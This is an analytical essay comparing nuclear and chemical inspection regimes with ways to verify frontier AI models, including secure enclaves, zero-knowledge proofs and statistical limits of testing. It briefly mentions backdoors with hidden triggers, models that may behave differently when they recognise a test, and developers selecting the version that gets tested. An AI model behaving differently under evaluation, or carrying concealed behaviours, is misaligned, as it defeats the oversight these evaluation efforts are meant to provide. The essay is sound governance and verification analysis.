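Rules for a shared laboratory cover only what governments bring into it. A state worried about a model its rival keeps at home has to inspect the rival's own sites, which contain secrets the rival will want to protect. Antarctic observers seldom face this problem, but four other inspection systems do.

| | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Argentine-Brazilian agency (ABACC) | Chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) | Nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) |
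|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | All nuclear material in peaceful use | All nuclear material | Chemical weapons and listed chemicals | Very little |
| Who enters | Inspectors the state has accepted | Each country's experts inspect the other | International inspectors | Nobody, until the treaty is in force |
| What a state may hide | Sensitive designs | Centrifuge designs | Anything unrelated to chemical weapons | Everything inside its sites |
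| Who judges | A board of 35 governments | A joint commission, alongside the IAEA | A council of 41 governments | Each state for itself |
| What follows refusal | A report to the UN Security Council | The other country may end the agreement | Loss of rights, or referral to the UN | Missing data, with no penalty |

### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its accounting and inspections are called safeguards, which are different from the safeguards built into an AI model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and must accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material in peaceful use.

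*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's template for these agreements, covers nuclear material in a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. If two states dispute a province, the one that runs a reactor there has to declare the fuel, and inspectors can count it without deciding who owns the province.

A new member has about a month to send the agency a list of all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the list and then track every change to it. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 100 and ships out 80. Its books should show 520. If inspectors find only 517, the other 3 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". A small gap is normal because uranium sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect. The agency therefore reports the figure with its margin of error.

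The agreement also limits how intrusive the agency can be, based on the quantity of material. Its text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, caps yearly routine inspections of plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. The cap is 30√E person-days or 450, whichever is greater, where E is the amount of material, weighted so that plutonium and highly enriched uranium count most. If E is 400, the cap is 600 person-days. Four times as much material only doubles the cap, to 1,200. A government can therefore estimate the burden before it signs.

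The agency proposes inspectors by name, and the state may reject any of them. If repeated rejections impede inspections, the agency's board can take up the matter. Inspectors give a week's notice for most routine visits and 24 hours' notice for visits to the most sensitive material, and they can make some visits unannounced. They take measurements and samples but may not operate the plant.

States can keep a good deal secret from inspectors. Inspectors read especially sensitive designs on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can also have an accounting boundary around a secret process, so that inspectors count what goes in and out. It can remove material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor, without telling the agency anything classified.

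If the agency can't verify that a state has diverted nothing, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The state may take disputes about the agreement to arbitration, except a dispute over whether the agency can verify this.

### The Additional Protocol and the five exempt states

Iraq exposed a serious gap in comprehensive safeguards. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it let inspectors count its declared material while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to sign. According to the IAEA, the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about undeclared as well as declared activities.

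Under the Protocol, a state also declares nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines and its ten-year plans. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. The state may ask for managed access, which lets it hide commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. But it must still let inspectors do enough to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material.

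By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 had Additional Protocols, according to the IAEA. The agency's findings are weaker without a Protocol. For 2024, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use in 31 states with comprehensive safeguards but no Protocol.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have much lighter obligations. Under "voluntary offers", each lists civilian facilities that the agency may inspect, and the agency selects some of them. These states may also withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States' Additional Protocol has a "National Security Exclusion" that lets the country refuse access to activities of direct national security significance. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the American government's article-by-article analysis, explains that the country would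 give information and access to help the agency get better at finding secret programmes in states without nuclear weapons. It also notes that the Protocol contains no disarmament commitments.

### Two states that stopped cooperating

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The country declared that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. It expelled the inspectors in late 2002, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

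A comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT, so leaving the treaty ends the inspections. Other governments have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. In practice the agency can only wait, and its plan for *Safeguards in 2025* included staying ready to return "if and when requested". The inspectors had used a few samples to detect a false declaration, but they had no way to make North Korea open the two sites.

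Iran stayed in the treaty but stopped most of the inspections. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations, mainly by failing for years to explain signs of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In Cairo that September, Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures, but Iran cancelled them on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

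The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that by June 2026, of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran had declared, inspectors could visit only the three at the Bushehr power station. They could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Their last estimate, for 13 June 2025, included 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. That contains roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope bombs need, and the agency can't rule out that 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Satellite pictures showed vehicles at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the agency could not see inside.

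Iran argued that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency replied that a state cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances. Iran has a fair complaint, since attackers bombed sites it had opened to inspectors. But this doesn't explain why it also barred inspectors from the ten facilities outside Bushehr that the June 2025 attacks left untouched.

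The board was slow to act on its own finding. Its statute requires it to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it deferred the report in June 2025 to give Iran time, and again that September, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It finally reported Iran on 9 September 2026, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, 2026). bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and 8 abstentions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged sanctions unlikely because China and Russia can veto them.

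When the Council met in October, both countries opposed even putting the subject on the agenda. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told the meeting that his inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and drawn conclusions about 179 states (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). In November the agency still could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing, and was urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

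### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment in secret, largely under military governments, and neither belonged to the NPT at the time. Argentina revealed its programme in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. Both countries had civilian governments by 1987, when Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney invited Alfonsín to a Brazilian enrichment plant a year later.

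In 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro. Both countries declare their nuclear material to a common accounting system, and inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Many of these inspectors work for national nuclear bodies the rest of the time, so each government has experts who have seen the other's plants.

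A commission with two members from each country runs the agency. If one country seriously breaches the 1991 agreement, the other may suspend or end it. The IAEA inspects alongside ABACC under an agreement that took effect in 1994, and draws its own conclusions. Those separate conclusions give outsiders some protection if the two neighbours decide to overlook each other's cheating.

The best-known dispute was between Brazil and the IAEA. In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende with centrifuges that its navy had developed. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Brazil hid the centrifuges behind panels to protect their design, and the IAEA objected that this prevented verification. Under a compromise reached that November, Brazil made the panels smaller, so that inspectors could see the pipes and valves connected to the centrifuges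 but not the centrifuges. The plant opened in 2006.

Inspectors could accept this because uranium does not disappear inside a centrifuge. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. If it produces 111 kilograms enriched to 4% and leaves 889 kilograms of waste at 0.3%, the uranium-235 coming out is 4.44 + 2.67 = 7.11 kilograms, the same amount that went in. If the waste contains only 0.2%, inspectors know, without seeing the centrifuges, that nearly 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 is missing.

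The calculation fails if someone feeds in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe and takes it out the same way, so inspectors needed to see the pipes. Brazil and the inspectors had been arguing about how much of the machine Brazil should show, and they could settle the argument once they had worked out which kind of cheating each view would reveal.

ABACC is the closest precedent for mutual inspection between rivals, but Argentina and Brazil were only mild rivals. They had not fought a war since 1852, their programmes were at a similar stage, and their civilian leaders had already decided against a nuclear arms race. Inspection helped them trust that decision. ABACC is much weaker evidence that inspection could persuade two hostile governments to make such a decision.

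### Managed access at a chemical plant

Chemical weapons are harder to track than uranium because thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that could be used to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and nearly every state has joined. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and industrial sites that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors.

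The convention also lets a member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. Managed access made this acceptable to governments with secrets. Suppose inspectors arrive at a drug company's laboratory because another government suspects that it makes nerve agent. The company can lock away papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can insist that the inspectors' instruments test only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals, so that the inspectors don't learn the recipe for its new drug. If a building is too sensitive to open completely, the inspectors may choose a few of its rooms at random to inspect. But whenever the state withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way.

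The inspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection altogether. The OPCW's executive council can stop one only within 12 hours and with the votes of three-quarters of its 41 members. In Antarctic fisheries, by contrast, one objection prevents action. The inspected state then gets at least 12 hours' notice and may keep the inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, so they should be inside within about five days of the notice.

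No state has ever requested such an inspection, even though governments have publicly accused other members of cheating. A request is risky for the accuser, because five days may be enough to remove the evidence, and an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. A request might also reveal how the accuser's spies learned about the site, or lead the accused state to demand an inspection in return. Some defenders of the procedure think it deters cheating even if nobody uses it. That may be true, but nobody can observe the cheating it prevented, and governments may gradually stop believing that anyone would invoke it.

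Members have instead relied on less confrontational investigations. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had continued to use chemical weapons. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, though none of them had requested a challenge inspection in the eight years since it joined.

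The laboratory rules show that inspectors can get a yes or no to a narrow question while the owner keeps almost everything else private. Several technical methods for testing AI models have the same aim. But the record also suggests that a right to demand an AI test may go unused if demanding one amounts to an accusation. Routine tests of every developer would avoid this problem.

### Monitoring without a treaty in force

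The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt have not done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

The treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready when the treaty takes effect, so the signatories had to build the system first. They set up and fund a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, which has built about 300 of the 337 planned facilities. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Host countries generally own and run the stations on their territory under separate agreements with the commission, and these agreements do not depend on the treaty being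 in force.

The system's stations can detect a bomb test without a declaration from the government responsible or a visit to its territory, because that government cannot stop the ground from shaking in other countries. The treaty provides for on-site inspections once it is in force, but each would need votes from 30 of the 51 members of an executive council.

The commission sends signatories the raw data and a list of analysed events, from which it can filter out those that look natural. The treaty leaves governments to judge whether a state has broken the ban, partly because the evidence is often incomplete. In 2009, the stations recorded North Korea's test as an event that looked like an explosion, but they found no radioactive gas to confirm that it was nuclear. A Japanese station detected the gas 55 days after the 2013 test.

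Governments also had political reasons to keep the decision for themselves. States with good intelligence did not want an international office to overrule them, and others did not want it to accuse them. The arrangement also protects the data, because a suspected state would have more reason to attack the commission's methods or withhold readings from its own stations if the commission ruled on guilt. The disadvantage is that two governments can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and nobody has the authority to settle the disagreement.

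States can still withhold data. In August 2019, after a deadly accident involving a nuclear-powered device at a Russian missile range, several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting. A Russian official said that sending their data was voluntary. Other countries' stations kept working, so the missing data weakened only part of the network's coverage, and it drew attention to Russia.

An AI body could copy the division of labour without waiting for a treaty. It could publish test scores and leave governments to decide what they mean, much as the International Network's guide already leaves out interpretation. Copying the sensors would be much harder, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model without causing tremors that sensors in another country could detect.

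### Which of these conditions AI meets

Three of these systems began by agreeing on what to count. The IAEA and ABACC count kilograms of uranium and plutonium, while the OPCW has lists of chemicals. AI evaluators measure what a model can do, which has no natural unit, and their results depend on how well they prompt the model. They also can't compare what enters a facility with what leaves and what remains, as inspectors do at Resende. If someone copies a model's weights, the original is still there, so a count at the laboratory would show nothing missing.

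Chips are easier to count than models because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones. The American rule on remote access already measures data centres by their computing power. But a count of chips shows how much a state could compute, not what it has trained. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from fewer chips, so a limit that catches every dangerous model today may miss some in two years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes far more slowly.

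A joint body might do better to agree on a short list of forbidden or worrying abilities, as the chemists did with their substances. It could then test whether a model can, for example, take over a simulated power grid without help. A failure would be less conclusive than a chemical test that finds no listed substance, because the same model might succeed the next day with better prompts.

States have no baseline declaration for AI either. The nearest thing is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, normally 10²⁵ computing operations in training. These notifications come from companies and concern the European market, so neither the United States nor China would learn from them what the other's government has trained for its own use.

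A false declaration about AI models would also be harder to expose than one about plutonium. North Korea's plutonium contained chemical evidence of when it had been separated, but a government could delete a model from the servers it shows inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Inspectors would then have to rely on logs and chip records that the government might have altered.

Iran's experience gives governments a further reason not to declare anything. A list of data centres that helps inspectors could also help an air force choose targets. Iran's enemies had their own intelligence, so the attacks did not necessarily depend on information from the agency. Even so, a government deciding whether to disclose its largest AI sites will notice that declared facilities were among the targets.

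Governments can withdraw their consent to AI evaluation. All four systems also allowed withdrawal, because states would probably not have joined otherwise. An NPT member must give three months' notice and state its reasons, which at least warns everyone else. By contrast, when the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, its order took effect the same evening. Its later request about the British institute became public only through the press. An AI agreement could keep the right to leave but require notice and a commitment to finish any test under way. Such a rule might not hold a state to the notice period, since North Korea left the NPT on its own timetable anyway.

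### An "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 OpenAI suggested that a body like the IAEA could check compliance with safety standards and track computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea but said that "only member states can create it" (TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*).

The comparison to nuclear oversight became popular again in September 2026. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the international body that Norway and Finland had proposed to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). In the same week, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), former Irish president Mary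 Robinson and former OPCW head Ahmet Üzümcü argued that governments have managed global risks before and must now do the same for AI.

Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues that the UN has concentrated on how countries receive AI and has no technical staff who can examine the laboratories that produce it. Britain and the United States test frontier models before release, and he sees no reason why the other 191 UN members should lack the same assurance. He points out that the IAEA works inside nuclear facilities and gives countries without a nuclear programme an assurance that none could provide for itself. He also thinks AI companies have reasons to cooperate, because they already submit to voluntary tests and can cite the results.

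Accascina is right that many countries depend on tests they cannot run. The events of June strengthened his point, since the White House decided alone who could use models whose effects would cross borders. But the IAEA mostly provides assurance about states without nuclear weapons. It doesn't verify how many warheads the United States or China has, or inspect the laboratories that design them. Those two countries also have most of the frontier AI developers. An agency that copied the nuclear rules closely would have its strongest powers over countries with little frontier AI, and in the United States and China it would see only what those governments offered.

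The nuclear bargain would also be hard to repeat. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would pursue disarmament, and partly because they wanted to know that their neighbours were not building bombs. An AI agency would need to give Washington and Beijing something in return for opening their laboratories. The most plausible offer is a view of each other's, which makes ABACC a better model than the IAEA for this part of its work.

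Some opponents reject the idea on principle. In February 2026 the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the administration totally rejected global oversight of AI, which he associated with bureaucracy and centralised control (Origo's *ENSZ főtitkár* (2026), a Hungarian report). President Trump still opposed "globalist" regulation in November. An agency could open without the United States, but it would lack reliable access to the American laboratories its members most want to examine.

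Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that verification was technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced research, the huge number of users, and how quickly AI spreads into civilian and military systems. He was responding to a proposal for a comprehensive ban, and his objection to that is strong. It is weaker against testing only the few dozen most capable models, because inspectors would not have to follow every copy in use. Secrecy would still be a problem, since a government would have to admit that a model exists before anyone could test it.

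The Institute for Law and AI raises a broader doubt about borrowing from intergovernmental organisations founded decades ago. It notes that the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties, and that states often extend existing bodies and rules instead of creating new ones. The IAEA took decades to become the agency that people now want to copy, while AI developers release new frontier models every few months. Its template for comprehensive safeguards came in 1972, 15 years after its founding, and the Additional Protocol, which addressed secret sites, came 25 years later.

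A modest version of the agency could begin by serving countries that want tests but cannot run them. It could employ permanent evaluators, test published models, and examine private ones when their developers and home states agree. This would address much of Accascina's concern about access to expertise. However, the evaluators would still need the American or Chinese government's consent to examine an unreleased model from that country.

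## Testing a model without handing it over

A home government that allows a foreign test will probably not let the evaluators take the model away, and the evaluators may not want to show the developer their questions. Questions about chemical weapons can be hazardous in themselves. The AI Security Institute lists expertise in national-security risks among the advantages of testing by state bodies, but questions that draw on secret intelligence could reveal that intelligence.

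A test question also loses its value once the developer has it, because the developer may train a model on it, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

If a model's weights are published, another state can test it without the developer handing it over. In July 2026 the British and American institutes reported a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, according to the AI Security Institute. When the weights are private, one side has had to take a risk. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, either the company sends its model to the evaluator or the evaluator sends its questions to the company. OpenMined,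 a nonprofit, makes software meant to spare both sides that choice.

### Four ways to run the test

| | Remote queries | Testers on the premises | Sealed computing environment | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Questions the developer can read | People and their questions | Encrypted weights and encrypted questions | Private weights and public questions |
| What comes out | Answers | Findings, minus any redactions | Whatever both sides agreed to release | A score and a proof of it |
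| What the developer must trust | The evaluator not to copy the model through its answers | The testers not to carry secrets to a rival | The chip maker and the approved software | The mathematics and the proof software |
| What the evaluator must trust | The developer to keep no record and connect the right model | The staff to show it the right systems | The chip maker and the approved software | The same, and that these are the right weights |
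| Main cost | Computing time | Months of staff time | Code review and legal agreements | Heavy extra computation |
| Tried by late 2026 | Routinely | At Anthropic and OpenAI | On one private Google model | In research demonstrations |

Remote queries are the cheapest option, but the developer's server receives every question in readable form. Evaluators have long relied on contracts and developers' promises not to keep logs. A private testing firm can sue if a developer breaks such a promise, but rival governments may have no court that both accept. Remote testing can also miss backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger and are what a suspicious government most wants to find. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting them.

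Testers on the developer's premises can see much more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests models, company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers could not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

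OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

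States could borrow the rules on redaction, which resemble managed access in chemical inspection. Getting a rival's testers into the building would be harder. Developers already worry that evaluators from private organisations will take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports discussions about having laboratory staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Watching a foreign government's testers would not stop them from remembering what they saw. The testers would also expose their own questions to the host if they ran them on the host's machines.

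### A computer that neither side can look into

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. The manufacturer also builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Outsiders can therefore check what the software will do with their data before they send any. Engineers call this check attestation.

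Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a double-blind test that uses an enclave as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to a test, and one of them rents the enclave.
2. Each asks the enclave for its signed hash and compares it with the software it expects.
3. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, to make sure the two will work together.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
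5. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The code review can expose trade secrets, so the proposed solution is to let each side black out parts of its code. Software in the enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The developer can hide how its model does arithmetic, for example, but cannot use the hidden code to leak the test questions.

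*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial of the idea in 2024 with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. They used harmless stand-ins: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and preparing and approving the test took the other 96%. Preparation and approval would surely take far longer if the participants had real secrets and distrusted one another.

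The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and Singapore's institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions. AVERI's came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's were meant to draw out content that would be harmful there. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

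*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, presented the method as ending the trade-off between exposing the model and exposing the test. Trask and colleagues are more cautious in the technical report. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering to remove, so nobody outside Google could inspect everything. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system to check it.

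An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. The cloud company is usually separate from the developer, but in this pilot Google was both. AVERI therefore relied on the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, to keep its questions from Google, and on Google's good faith about the code AVERI could not inspect. That may be reasonable between organisations on good terms, but a government with classified questions would want a different host. The 2024 trial, which ran in Microsoft's cloud, at least separated the developer from the host.

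Intel, NVIDIA and AMD are all American, so a Chinese evaluator would have to believe that Washington had not ordered any of them to weaken their chips or hand over keys. An American developer would be just as reluctant to load its weights onto a Chinese chip. With an enclave, one side has to trust the other's chip industry instead of its laboratory, which may be no easier for these two governments.

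Physical checks could help. For instance, two governments might choose a machine at random from ordinary stock, guard it together and disconnect it from the internet. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that access such as data-centre inspections could often substitute for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification and warns that combining methods poorly can create new weaknesses instead of covering old ones.

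Running a model in an enclave slows it by less than 5%, according to NVIDIA's own figures for the chip, which Trask and colleagues cite. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10,943,400 to develop the method. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. The pilot used a single H100 chip, whereas the largest models need many chips that exchange data constantly. The timing of those exchanges could reveal how a model is built, so engineers have to solve that problem before a developer would trust an enclave with its best model.

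### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) lists the three conditions such a proof must meet: an honest prover can convince the verifier, a dishonest prover has almost no chance of doing so, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to AI testing in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer fixes a set of weights, runs the test and attaches a proof that those weights produced the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. This would suit rival governments because the proof does not depend on whose chip did the calculation.

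However, the method hides only the model, since the questions in their demonstration were public. It would work for a maths test, but not for a test about nerve agents, where the questions must also stay secret. To hide the questions as well, the developer would have to run the model on encrypted data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, mentions such techniques as a research alternative to enclaves. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become more efficient before evaluators could rely on them at scale. For now, a proof is realistic for a small model and a public test, but governments have the least need for one in that case.

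### What 300 clean trials show

However evaluators get access, they still have to decide how much a result proves. Suppose an institute runs 300 independent trials of a model's safeguards and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be lower, but a higher one would probably have produced a failure. Even a 1% failure rate could do a lot of harm, since a model that receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day would help with about 100 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean trials.

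The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the institute asked only 30 different questions, ten times each, and the model nearly always responded the same way to a given question, the 300 trials would provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the bound would be close to 10%.

Two honest institutes can get different results from the same model. If its true failure rate is 0.3%, each institute has a 41% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. Nearly half the time, one will report no failures and the other at least one, purely by chance.

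Differences between versions are a more serious problem. Say the two institutes divide the work and run 150 clean trials each. If they tested the same version with questions from the same pool, they can combine their trials and claim a bound of 1%. If the developer updated the model between the two sets of trials, each institute can claim only 2%, and only for the version it tested.

Different prompts can produce a much larger gap. A model might fail on 0.1% of plain requests for help with a crime but on 5% of requests disguised as part of a novel. An institute that tries 300 plain requests would then have a 74% chance of seeing no failures, while one that tries 300 disguised requests should see about 15. Both results would be accurate for the prompts tested, but the combined rate of about 2.5% would depend on how many prompts of each kind the institutes used.

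The institutes should agree on the model version, the pool of questions and the number of trials before testing starts. An enclave could record all three without revealing the questions to the developer.

### Limits that better access cannot remove

The model that people use may differ from the one the evaluators tested. Developers often keep changing a model until its release, so a long test beforehand may cover a version that never reaches the public. A developer could also choose which version to submit. Trask and colleagues cite a company that privately entered 27 versions of a model in a public ranking and published the best one.

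Attestation can help evaluators check that a public service is using the same weights they tested. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a model in an enclave and lets the public verify which versions of the model, software and standing instructions Microsoft has approved. Evaluators could record the hash of the weights they tested and later compare it with the hash of the weights in the service. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was trivial or dangerous. A match also proves nothing about copies that run outside the service.

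Developers may also want evaluators to test a compressed version of the model, which takes less computing power to run. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the enclave compresses the model itself and records the hashes of both versions. This proves that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike on a dangerous task.

Results also depend on how much work the evaluators let an AI agent do. The British institute measures this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. For models released over the past year, progress also looked about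 60% faster at the higher limit.

Two institutes with different budgets could therefore both correctly report 2 hours and 14 hours for the same model. The AI Security Institute has used the lower limit because it makes models easier to compare, while accepting that it understates what they can do. A joint body would have to choose between a cheap, uniform limit and one that reveals more but could cost up to 20 times as much per task. It should at least publish the budget with the score. Otherwise, a poorer member that tested on its own might mistake a low score from the small budget it could afford for evidence that the model was safe.

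Some models may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Charnock and colleagues say Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

### Which disputes over control remain

A sealed test would do most to ease disputes about theft. A home government has less reason to fear evaluators who never receive the weights, and if the enclave is on its own territory, the weights need not leave the country. The evaluators' government can likewise use its questions without showing them to the developer. Both sides can also check that the score came from the agreed model and questions.

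An enclave can also limit what a rival learns from the result. Computer scientists use the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each enters a balance into a program that both have checked. The program outputs only who has more, then deletes the balances. Two governments could similarly have an enclave output only whether a model scored below an agreed limit on a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

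If a yes-or-no answer cut the rival's gain from 5 to 2 while the state still gained 1, the break-even k in Grieco's formula would rise from 0.25 to 1. A more suspicious state could then accept the test. The agreement would have to restrict repeat tests, because an evaluator who changed the pass mark each time could work out a score between 0 and 100 to the nearest point with seven answers.

Keeping the questions secret can start a new dispute about whether they were fair. A developer that fails a test it has never seen may suspect the evaluator of writing unfair questions or grading dishonestly, and a rival government would have a motive to do both. Experts from a third country could review the questions beforehand. The evaluator could also publish a random sample afterwards, but it could not reuse those questions.

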